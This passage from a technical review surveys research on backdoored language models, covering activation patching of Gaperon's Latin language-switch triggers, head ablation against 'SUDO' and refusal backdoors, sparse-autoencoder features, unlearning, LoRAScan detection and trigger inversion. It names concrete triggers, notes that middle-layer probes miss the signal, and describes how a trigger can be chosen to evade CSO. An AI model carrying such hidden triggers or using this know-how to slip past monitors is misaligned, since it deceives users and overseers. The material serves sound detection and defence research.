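The two Gaperon studies looked mostly at different parts of the model, which may explain why one finds a few prominent heads and the other finds an effect spread over many. Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model assembles the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found heads mostly in the upper third of the model, including one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. Denoising favours late heads because their saved activations already contain the assembled signal. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, they too found that the trigger's representation forms early.

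They also used different measures. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads by raw effect, without dividing by the trigger's total effect, so a head could have a much larger effect than its neighbours and still account for only a small share of the total. Kulumba and colleagues reported effects as shares of the total.

Apart from the attention in layer 17, Kulumba and colleagues found no component in layers 8 to 30 that moved the output towards French, although some of the heads in the other study are in layers 27 and 30. They patched each layer's attention as a whole, so heads pushing towards English may have cancelled out heads pushing towards French. The two studies also used different corrupted inputs and output measures. Patching the individual heads of layers 27 and 30 with the recovery metric would help resolve this discrepancy.

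### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues also tested whether the signal looks like French as it passes through the model. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to estimate the probability that the text is French. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, the estimated probability was close to zero in layers 17 to 26 and rose to nearly 1 only at the end. Yet corrupting the last position anywhere in that range removed the switch to French, so the signal had to be there. The researchers infer that it travels in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to the one that separates French from English, which is the "latent detour" in their title.

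Their own measurements weaken this inference. To find the natural French direction, they subtracted the activations for English sentences from those for their French translations and averaged the differences over 30 pairs. The pairs agreed on a common direction only in layers 0 to 5. The direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposedly hidden, so the researchers acknowledge that the signal has no stable axis to be orthogonal to. They rely instead on the patching experiments, which show that the last position carries the signal but don't show the signal's direction.

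The probes can't establish the angle either. A probability near zero can hide a real shift towards French. If a probe's log-odds rose from −10 to −5, its estimate would go from 0.005% to 0.7%, and both would look like zero on a graph. The probes are also underdetermined, because thirty pairs give only 60 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions can separate the two languages perfectly. One such probe might miss a signal that another would detect. A more direct test would remove the part of the triggered activation that lies along the probe's direction, patch in the rest, and see whether the model still switches to French.

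Whatever the geometry, someone monitoring the middle layers with these probes would have had no sign that the model was about to write French.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, or probes, on activations from backdoored Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B models to distinguish prompts with and without a trigger. The probes were 90–100% accurate from layer 1 onwards. But they may only detect that a certain phrase is in the prompt, which a model without a backdoor would also represent. Training the same probes on the models from before poisoning would show how much of the accuracy depends on the backdoor.

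### The choice of corrupted input

A patching result describes the difference between two inputs, so it depends on what replaces the trigger. Noise is a risky replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the original answer if the noise is slightly too weak. Noise that is too strong disrupts more than the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues inspected ten outputs from noise-corrupted runs and found repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense in six of them.

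They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". The results with noise and with English words agreed to within about 3 percentage points in layers 7, 15 and 31 and for the last MLP. But in layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with English words.

The formula's denominator can't explain this. English words gave a corrupted LD of about −2.4, against −0.9 for noise, which makes the denominator larger and should lower recovery. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise at the other trigger positions feeds meaningless input to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which ruins the signal even after the researchers have restored the last position, while English words let those heads work normally.

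The last position therefore holds much of the trigger signal earlier than the noise experiments suggest. Kulumba and colleagues maintain that both methods place the midpoint of the S-shaped curve in layers 4 and 5, but with English words recovery is already close to half in layer 3. Lasnier and colleagues, whose fake triggers were also readable text, found that the representation in this model forms within the first 7.5–12.5% of its depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4.

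| Replacement for the trigger | What differs from the triggered run | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | the trigger and any readable text in its place | can disrupt the model in general |
| Common English words | the trigger and the presence of Latin | also picks out components that respond to any Latin |
| Fake Latin phrase | the particular words | each phrase has quirks, so several are needed |
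| Genuine trigger with one word replaced | that word only | shows little if the other words are enough |

The last row matters most for a trigger with several parts, and neither Gaperon study patched between inputs of this kind. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads assemble different words of the Latin phrase and that the model then adds the results, which would explain why word order matters so little. Their corrupted runs replace the whole phrase at once, so these runs can't show which head depends on which word. Replacing one word at a time and repeating the measurements on individual heads would test this explanation.

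### Ablating heads in fine-tuned backdoors

Most planted backdoors come from fine-tuning, and *Backdoor Attribution* covers three such backdoors in each of two models. The first makes the model mislabel a news article when certain sentences surround it. The second makes it refuse every request that begins with "Current year: 2024". The third makes it answer harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

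Yu and colleagues first average each head's output at the last position over many triggered prompts. They then insert this average into runs on prompts without the trigger, one head at a time, and measure how much more likely the backdoor output becomes:

> effect = P(output | prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(output | prompt)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the backdoor output. The exponent turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token, so long outputs don't score lower because of their length. This score can be computed in one pass, whereas measuring the attack success rate requires generating a response. To check the ranking, the researchers set the top heads to zero on triggered prompts and see whether the backdoor still works.

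According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads lowers the attack success rate by more than 90%, but the full results are more mixed. The table gives the success rate after ablating the top-ranked heads, where 32 heads are about 3% of the total.

| Model and backdoor | No ablation | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
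| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, harmful answers | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2, lose more than 90% of their success rate. Yu and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper.

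The method ranks heads by denoising and checks them by ablation, and a head that ranks highly can still fail the ablation check. In the Llama-2 refusal backdoor, inserting the output of one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20%. But the backdoor still worked 98.4% of the time after the 16 top-ranked heads were ablated, so other components can evidently produce the refusal without them.

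Removing eight attention heads from Llama-2 had almost no effect on the wrong-label backdoor, but removing sixteen nearly disabled it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the heads work together. Each head may contribute a little, with the label changing once enough of them are gone, or the ranking may have placed a few essential heads between ninth and sixteenth. Ablating only those eight would show which explanation is right. Ablating 32 random heads would be a useful control, since severe damage to a model can stop it from producing any particular output.

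Single heads seem to matter more in some other models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating one head in a critical layer lowered the attack success rate by 38.2–60.2%, depending on the trigger. This ablation made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still passed on information but no longer selected any. That makes the numbers hard to compare with those for zeroed heads. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes training a mask to select which components to keep, instead of ranking heads separately. A mask can in principle capture heads that matter only in combination.

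Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from the residual stream at the last position of a single layer lowered the success rate on triggered prompts to below 5% for four of the six backdoors, and to 25% and 56% for the other two. Adding it on prompts without a trigger produced the backdoor behaviour 27–100% of the time. Vectors built from random heads had little effect. These results are for the best layer in each case, so they somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness. They show that the vector carries a signal that can activate the backdoor, but not which words of the trigger the signal comes from.

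A fall in the attack success rate may not mean that the model behaves normally again. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a replication of the refusal experiments. The original measure counts only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The replication found similar success rates by that measure, and ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the rate to 65%. But 58 of the 256 responses were variations such as "We are sorry", and when the author counted every refusal, the rate was about 99%. The ablation had changed the wording of the refusals far more than how often the model refused.

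The results for the vector held up better, but not well. By the original measure, subtracting it removed 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5. When another language model judged whether the answers were good, relative to each model's usual standard, the figures were 46% and 28%. The layer where the vector seemed to work best also depended on the measure. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the fewest exact refusals, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

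Ablation also worsened the models' responses to prompts without a trigger. Qwen2.5 gave worse answers after losing only two heads, and both models started refusing harmless requests. The heads therefore also contribute to normal behaviour, like the shared language heads in Gaperon.

### Earlier evidence for MLPs

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), the first attempt to analyse the internal mechanism of a language model backdoor, suggested that the mechanism relied on MLPs rather than attention heads. Lamparth and Reuel trained tiny three-layer transformers on lists of positive and negative words. The models learned to continue positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words, except that one positive trigger word made them switch to negative words. Replacing the output of any MLP with its average value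 removed this switch completely. Doing the same to the attention output strengthened the switch in the second layer and made the model's output incoherent in the first. Models whose MLPs were frozen during poisoning could still learn a weak backdoor, but they needed 50% more training.

Activation patching gave inconclusive results in these models. Patching in almost any activation from an input without the trigger eliminated the negative words, so the method couldn't separate important modules from unimportant ones. Lamparth and Reuel suspected that the patches disrupted the model too much. To confirm the role of the MLPs, they replaced whole modules with simple matrices built from the main directions of the modules' activations. They could strengthen or weaken the backdoor by adjusting the scale of each direction.

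The trigger's design may explain some of the difference from Gaperon. In the tests on tiny models, the trigger was one word at the end of a two-word input, so an MLP could respond to it without attention first collecting parts from several positions. A nine-token phrase requires attention heads to bring its tokens together before any MLP can respond to the whole phrase.

### What an auditor would need

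All of these experiments start from a prompt that triggers the backdoor. Without one, the researcher has no triggered activations to save and patch in. The backdoor vector and the probes of Yu and colleagues need triggered prompts too. The researcher must also know enough about the behaviour to measure it, for instance by choosing French and English indicator tokens, and must have a similar input that does not trigger the backdoor. An auditor who receives a suspicious model usually has none of these.

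Activation patching can use any input that triggers the backdoor, including a fragment that nobody planted. But it then traces the path that input takes through the model, and the planted trigger may take a different one.

In the Gaperon work, Lasnier and colleagues found the language heads without using a trigger, by comparing ordinary French and English text. Those heads included three to six of the ten that the triggers used. The researchers suggest monitoring heads known to control a behaviour. An auditor who suspected a specific hidden behaviour could find the heads that control its ordinary form and watch for activity that the prompt doesn't explain. Such activity would be a reason to examine the prompt, but the auditor would still have to wait for someone to supply the trigger.

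## Features that detect a trigger and features that cause the behaviour

Patching a whole head or layer moves everything it carries, and the trigger signal may be a small part of that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into smaller pieces, called features, that researchers can remove or add separately. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun and colleagues applied SAEs to the Gaperon models and found features that separate triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but many of these features had no effect on the language switch.

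### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

> h = f(x), with every hⱼ ≥ 0
>
> x̂ = b + Σ hⱼ dⱼ

Each position j in the list is a feature. The number hⱼ measures how strongly the feature fires, and dⱼ is its fixed direction in the model's activation space. The activation becomes a constant b plus a few of these directions, each scaled by its hⱼ. An activation in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 4,096 numbers, and the SAEs for that model had 32,768 or 131,072 features. Because so few features are active at once, researchers hope each will stand for something recognisable, such as French text.

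Antoun and colleagues ran two tests on the features they found:

- **Zeroing.** On triggered prompts, they set the feature to zero and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. If the model switches language less often, the switch depended on that feature.
- **Adding.** On clean prompts, they added the feature's direction to the activation, which researchers call steering. If the model switches language without a trigger, the feature is enough to cause the switch.

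The formula for adding a feature is x′ = x + α mⱼ dⱼ, where mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest value on clean prompts and α is a strength from 0.5 to 4.

The SAE's rebuilt activation x̂ never matches the original activation x exactly, and this mismatch can break the backdoor even if no feature is zeroed. The researchers therefore counted a zeroing result only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts when the SAE rebuilt the activation with every feature intact.

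### The detection score

To find features that respond to the trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 English prompts ending in a trigger with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of pre-training text. The translation requests help to exclude features that fire whenever the model is about to write French or German. A feature scored a hit if it fired on the last token of the trigger, and a false alarm if it fired on any token of the other texts. The F1 score combines two rates:

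> precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
>
> recall = hits / all triggered prompts
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even a low rate of false alarms sharply lowers the F1 score, because the ordinary text contains about 100 million tokens, or 20,000 for every triggered prompt. One feature in the last layer fired on 95% of triggered prompts and on only about one in 5,000 ordinary tokens, but its F1 was 0.32.

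The score is also lenient because the comparison texts include no fake Latin phrases and no triggers with a word missing. A feature that responded only to "Magnificat" in the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", could score close to 1, so a high F1 doesn't show that a feature needs the whole phrase. Replacing one word at a time and checking whether the feature still fires would show whether it does.

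Under the researchers' decision rule, a feature counts as a detector if it has a high F1, and as causal only if zeroing it suppresses the language switch or adding it induces the switch.

### Detectors that control nothing

The table gives the best results for SAEs at three sites in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained these SAEs on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. They ran each intervention on 100 prompts and used a language classifier to score the output. In the zeroing tests, they zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features at once.

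| Trigger and site | Best F1 | Switches after adding one feature | Fall in switches after zeroing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

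All three sites contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream give any control over the behaviour. Their effect on French depended on the SAE. Of the four residual SAEs compared, one had a feature that induced French 89% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 4%. Two of the four also broke the language switch just by reconstructing the activation, so results from zeroing their features would be uninformative.

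The next table compares layers and two types of SAE. A JumpReLU SAE turns off features that fall below a threshold. A Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and learns several nested sets of features at once. "Ordinary" means about 0.02% of the SAE's training examples contained a trigger, and "enriched" means about 1% did. Each entry gives the best F1, the switch rate after adding a feature, and the fall in percentage points after zeroing one. The three numbers can come from different SAEs.

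| Trigger | Layer | SAE training text | JumpReLU | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 15 | ordinary | 0.95 / 95% / 38 | 0.81 / 2% / 4 |
| French | 15 | enriched | 1.00 / 89% / 79 | 1.00 / 2% / 6 |
| French | 26 | ordinary | 0.30 / 5% / 6 | 0.13 / 2% / 1 |
| French | 26 | enriched | 0.87 / 28% / 6 | 0.96 / 2% / 2 |
| German | 15 | ordinary | 0.95 / 7% / 2 | 0.96 / 0% / 5 |
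| German | 15 | enriched | 1.00 / 0% / 92 | 1.00 / 5% / 90 |
| German | 26 | ordinary | 0.27 / 0% / 62 | 0.14 / 0% / 2 |
| German | 26 | enriched | 0.74 / 1% / 73 | 0.96 / 0% / 2 |

Features that detect the trigger poorly can still cause the behaviour. With ordinary training text, no German feature in layer 26 had an F1 above 0.27, yet zeroing a set of them cut the switch rate by 62 points. An investigator who discarded features with a low F1 would have missed them.

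In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, whether a feature appeared sufficient or necessary depended partly on which features the SAE had isolated. With SAEs trained on ordinary text, adding one feature in layer 8 produced French on 98% of clean prompts, but no valid zeroing test with these SAEs lowered the French rate by more than 5 points. In layer 12, zeroing cut the German rate by 86 points, but adding a feature produced German only 4% of the time. The French result looks like one input to an OR gate, and the German result like one input to an AND gate. With an SAE trained on enriched text, however, the French result in layer 8 was reversed. Zeroing lowered the French rate by at least 80 points, and adding a feature produced French at most 4% of the time.

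In an SAE trained on text without triggers, Antoun and colleagues found a layer-15 feature that made the larger model write German on 93% of clean prompts. A single direction can therefore be enough to induce German, which counts against their suggestion that German is hard to induce because the models saw so little of it in training. The SAEs trained on triggered text probably failed to isolate such a direction among the few features the researchers tested.

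### Why a feature can fire without causing anything

A feature's activity shows what information is present, but later layers may not use it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the general point that a causal claim about a feature requires an intervention.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which reflect the text the model is reading, from output features, which change what it writes. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activates on the word "primary". Adding it at moderate strength had no recognisable effect, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair when added at the right strength. In the two Gemma models they examined, input features were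 common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly as both. A feature that activates on a Latin phrase could therefore be purely an input feature.

It also matters where in the model the features come from. If earlier layers have already written the trigger signal to the residual stream, removing part of one layer's attention or MLP output leaves that signal in place. Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features of the larger model only in layers 15 and 26. Kulumba and colleagues had patched the entire attention and MLP outputs in those layers without moving the model towards French, so it is unsurprising that individual features from those outputs had little effect. Features from the attention in layer 17 or the MLP in layer 31, where patching did have an effect, would be a fairer test of whether such features can control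 the switch.

Near the output, a feature may reflect a result that earlier layers have already determined. In the residual stream of layer 31, the last layer, three features fired on French-triggered prompts. A gradient score ranked each of them among the 20 most influential features on 68–92% of the prompts. But adding any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and zeroing all three left the French rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as indicators of the language already selected. The result also suggests that gradient scores can be unreliable for identifying causes.

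### Zeroing one feature or the whole set

Zeroing a feature that carries the signal may not change the behaviour if other features carry the signal too. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) selected three features linked to philosophical and self-descriptive language in a small Qwen model without a planted backdoor. The features' directions were close to independent. Pushing activations away from any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but pushing away from all three turned these texts into sentence skeletons full of placeholders.

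Pushing the features together was a stronger intervention than pushing each one alone, so the researchers also tried random directions of comparable strength. A strict check for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 outputs after the combined push and 6 of 2,400 after the random pushes. The features could apparently substitute for each other, as in an OR gate, and testing them separately missed their joint role.

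In *LLM Forensics*, the whole candidate set usually had a slightly larger effect than its best single feature. The table shows the fall in the switch rate, in percentage points, for JumpReLU SAEs.

| Trigger, model and layer | SAE training text | Best single feature | Whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, 8B, layer 15 | enriched | 90 | 92 |
| French, 8B, layer 15 | enriched | 67 | 79 |
| French, 8B, layer 15 | ordinary | 23 | 38 |
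| German, 1B, layer 12 | ordinary | 60 | 86 |
| French, 8B, layer 26 | enriched | 17 | 6 |

None of these sets looks like a pure OR gate, because zeroing a single feature always had some effect. Most of the control in the first two rows came from one feature, while in the 1B model the others added 26 points. The sets contained at most ten features, chosen by F1, so they could have missed a backup feature that also fires on ordinary text.

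In the last row, zeroing the single feature had a larger effect than zeroing the set that contained it. Another feature in the set may have been suppressing French, so the effects of removing both cancelled out. Chance is just as plausible, because the single-feature figure is the highest of several noisy results. Zeroing the features in pairs, on more prompts, would distinguish these explanations and measure the interactions directly.

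None of these tests links a feature to a particular word of the trigger. The researchers always used the full phrase, so they could not have seen one feature respond to "Nocturnus" and another to "Aurorum".

### Removing one backdoor among eight

Some features detect both the French and German triggers. In the SAE that gave the strongest control over French, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It fires after either phrase, so its firing alone can't determine which language the model writes. Antoun and colleagues found shared detectors with an F1 of at least 0.8 in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, and in none of ten layers in the 1B model.

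If backdoors share mechanisms, removing one might disable others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families and eight backdoors, each triggered by three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative in tone, two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. The Gaperon models already had their language triggers, and further training added the other backdoors.

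To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They did this separately for each backdoor, starting from the same model each time. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause of the removal.

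In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one, but removing "BOB" barely affected it. Most of these relationships were mutual, but removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others, while removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence ones almost intact. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, as one would expect if they share a detector.

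To see how the removals changed the model, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each attention head and MLP had moved:

> shift = average distance between a component's activations before and after a removal, on prompts with trigger b
>
> CASD = Σ over components |shift after removing another backdoor − shift after removing b|

Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is low when removing another backdoor changes each component about as much as removing backdoor b itself would. Lower values were associated with a lower attack success rate for b, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the model. The success rate dropped abruptly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor kept working until the distance fell below roughly 300.

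This correlation is weaker evidence for shared machinery than it seems. Once a model stops switching to French, its activations on triggered prompts will change whatever the reason, so any successful removal should reduce the distance. CASD also compares only the size of each component's shift, so two removals that push a component equally far in different directions could look identical.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of the average activation changes that different triggers caused in models trained to answer harmful requests after a trigger. From the middle layers onwards, triggers of the same kind, such as two odd strings, changed activations in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0). For triggers of different kinds, such as an odd string and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.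 The researchers acknowledge that some of this may simply reflect similar outputs.

They then planted their own backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the success rate of a different, supposedly unknown trigger from 84% to 1%. Training the same backdoored model on refusals without any trigger lowered it only to 58%, so a general increase in refusals doesn't explain the whole effect. A dummy backdoor that added an insult to the answer did not reliably remove the harmful-answer backdoor.

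Iwahana and colleagues also removed a trigger with two parts, "2024" and a random string. Its success rate in three models fell from 32–66% to at most 1%. They reported no results for either part alone, so the random string may have triggered the behaviour without "2024".

Some of the sharing between backdoors may be in how models recognise triggers. Before the researchers planted "BadMagic", it already produced the backdoor behaviour 33% of the time in the Llama model that had learned the random string, compared with 5% for prompts without a trigger. Bouger and colleagues also warn that removing backdoors with their method may teach models to ignore any sequence of three strange words. Trigger recognition can't be the full explanation, because the "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived. When the researchers changed the positive-tone trigger to ten owl emojis,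 removing the positive-tone backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-tone one. This pair had shown little transfer in the original setup, so it is a poor test of whether the form of the trigger matters.

### Detecting triggered prompts with LoRAScan

A detector can be useful even if it plays no part in causing the behaviour. Obidov and colleagues designed *LoRAScan* to reject triggered prompts before a model with an untrusted LoRA adapter answers them. The adapter adds a second path beside some of the model's weight matrices W:

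> output = W x + (α/r) B A x

Matrix A compresses the activation x to r numbers, matrix B expands them again, and α sets the strength of the addition. At each place where the adapter attaches, the method measures the size of A x at every token and combines the largest value M with the average ā:

> spike score = M × log(1 + M/ā)

The score is high when a few tokens produce a much larger response than the rest. Before deployment, the method uses 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5% of attachment points where this score varies least. For each new prompt, it averages the rescaled scores from those points and rejects the prompt if the average is far above its normal range.

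Much of the method's success comes from choosing stable attachment points. With these points, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts overall, compared with 81% when it monitored every attachment point and 55% when it monitored a random 5% of them. The full method let 96.6% of clean prompts through. At these rates, if one prompt in 1,000 carried a trigger, only about 3% of rejected prompts would be triggered.

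Obidov and colleagues don't report a separate detection rate for composite triggers, but their totals give a lower bound. Composite triggers made up a fifth of the 12,475 triggered prompts, or 2,495, and the detector missed about 188 prompts in all. Even if every missed prompt had a composite trigger, the detector caught more than 92% of the composite-trigger prompts. The same bound applies to the independent triggers.

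A rejection does not identify which parts of the prompt set off the backdoor. The token with the largest spike is a clue, but the model can recognise an AND condition only after reading its last part, so the spike may appear there even if earlier parts were equally necessary. With an OR condition, the part with the largest spike may be unnecessary, because another part of the same prompt could trigger the behaviour on its own.

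As future work, the researchers propose masking tokens one at a time and measuring how much the spike score falls. This would be a deletion test that uses the spike score in place of the model's output. It would take little compute because the model needn't generate a response, but it would identify the tokens that affect the detector, which may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. An investigator would still have to run the shortened prompts to see whether the backdoor fires, and test combinations of tokens in case one trigger part can replace another.

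## Searching for an unknown trigger string

Most of the experiments so far began with a prompt that sets off the backdoor. An investigator who has only the model must first find such a prompt. Trigger inversion, or trigger reverse-engineering, reconstructs the trigger from the model itself. It has recovered short phrases from text classifiers and exact tags from models that produce a fixed sentence. Researchers have tested it much less on triggers whose parts must occur together, and most methods would probably work poorly on those.

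### The search as an optimisation problem

Suppose the investigator knows or guesses the backdoor's output y. Trigger inversion then looks for a string z that makes y as likely as possible on many different prompts x:

> z* = the string z with the lowest average of −log p(y | x with z added)

The average covers many prompts because a string that produces y on only one prompt may be specific to that prompt. Even so, the best string may not be the planted trigger. If y is the label "positive", adding "magnificent" to a negative film review may produce that label even in a model with no backdoor.

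This approach first succeeded on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse (2019) treats each class in turn as the attacker's target and looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign that class to every image. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) describes such methods as minimising a mask, which marks the pixels to change. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor, and the change approximates the trigger. The search is manageable because a classifier has few classes to try and pixel values vary continuously, which lets gradient descent improve the change in small steps.

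Text classifiers also have few classes, but their input is made of discrete tokens. PICCOLO (2022) therefore optimises token embeddings, which vary continuously. However, the best embedding may lie between those of real tokens and so correspond to no actual text.

Finding a trigger is harder still in models that write text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists four obstacles: tokens are discrete, the trigger must work on many prompts, the search has several objectives, and the target output is unknown. In practice, the objective swings up and down during optimisation without settling, and there are far too many strings to try them all.

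### Growing a trigger one token at a time

One way to shrink the search is to build the string gradually. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, did this for small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", made the models label negative reviews as positive. The search has three steps:

1. Score every token alone and keep the best 20.
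2. Add every other token to each of the 20, in different orders, and keep the best 20 results.
3. Repeat until the string reaches a maximum length.

With 30,000 tokens, the second step scores about 1.2 million pairs, whereas an exhaustive search would score 900 million.

The main difficulty is that words with a strong positive meaning score better than the trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked single tokens by how far each shifted the label in a poisoned Flan-T5-small model. "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings, behind combinations such as "MUST seriously rivet". Strings of positive words also shifted the label almost completely in a clean model, so a large shift doesn't show that a backdoor exists.

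Both papers add a penalty for tokens that resemble the target class inside the model. In the later version, CSO (class subspace orthogonalization), the score to minimise is:

> score(z) = average of [p(true class) − p(target class)] + λ × average similarity

The similarity compares the change that z causes in the model's activation with the direction from an ordinary review of the true class to an ordinary review of the target class. A word like "magnificent" moves the activation the way a genuinely positive review would, so it gets a high penalty. The trigger changes the label by moving the activation in a different direction, so its penalty is low. With λ = 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to second place and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

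In the 2025 experiments, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The complete phrase ranked first or second in the two models for which the paper lists three-token results. The 2026 experiments covered four models and two tasks, with ten poisoned copies in each setting. When the trigger had three tokens, CSO found between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens across the ten copies, depending on the setting, while PICCOLO never found more than six. CSO wrongly flagged at most two of ten clean models in any setting.

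To get these results, the investigator needs a list of the possible labels and some clean examples of each. The search took about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version that optimises embeddings took 20 minutes, but it detects backdoors without recovering the trigger. An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO detected none of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". However, this choice makes the backdoor less secret, because other positive words also activate it, with a median success rate of 42%.

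With the token "seriously" alone, the model still rated the true label 80 percentage points more probable than the wrong one, on average. With the full phrase, it rated the wrong label 99 points more probable, so judged by its output, it treated the phrase almost as an AND condition. "Seriously" ranked second in the search mostly because of the penalty, which supplied 5.0 of its total score of 5.8. The search therefore relied on how the token changed the model's activations, since the labels alone would have provided little signal.

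### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, a scanner that Guangyu Shen and others presented in 2025, searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. This works because a model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned which word follows which in that sentence, and some of this knowledge still affects its output when the trigger is absent.

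BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's reply to a range of ordinary prompts. It then extends the reply with whichever tokens have a high average probability across the prompts. After most first tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but if the token begins the backdoor's output, the model keeps assigning high probability to the same continuation whatever the prompt. BAIT combines these probabilities into a Q-score and flags the model if the score is high enough.

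*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) says that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates on their own models. BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true output, and it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. It also failed to finish within 24 hours on gemma-3-270m because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

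In principle, BAIT should work equally well whatever the logic of the trigger, because it never tries to activate the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests of BAIT that included composite backdoors with pairs of short sentences as triggers. But BAIT recovers only the output, which is the y that the optimisation needs, so the investigator still doesn't know the trigger. BAIT also depends on a fixed output. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code writes different text each time, so there is no single sentence to recover.

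### Training a model to report its own trigger

A model that has learned a trigger stores information about it in its weights, so researchers have tried to make the model state the trigger. Simply asking fails because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour usually can't name the trigger when given the behaviour. Researchers call this limitation the reversal curse.

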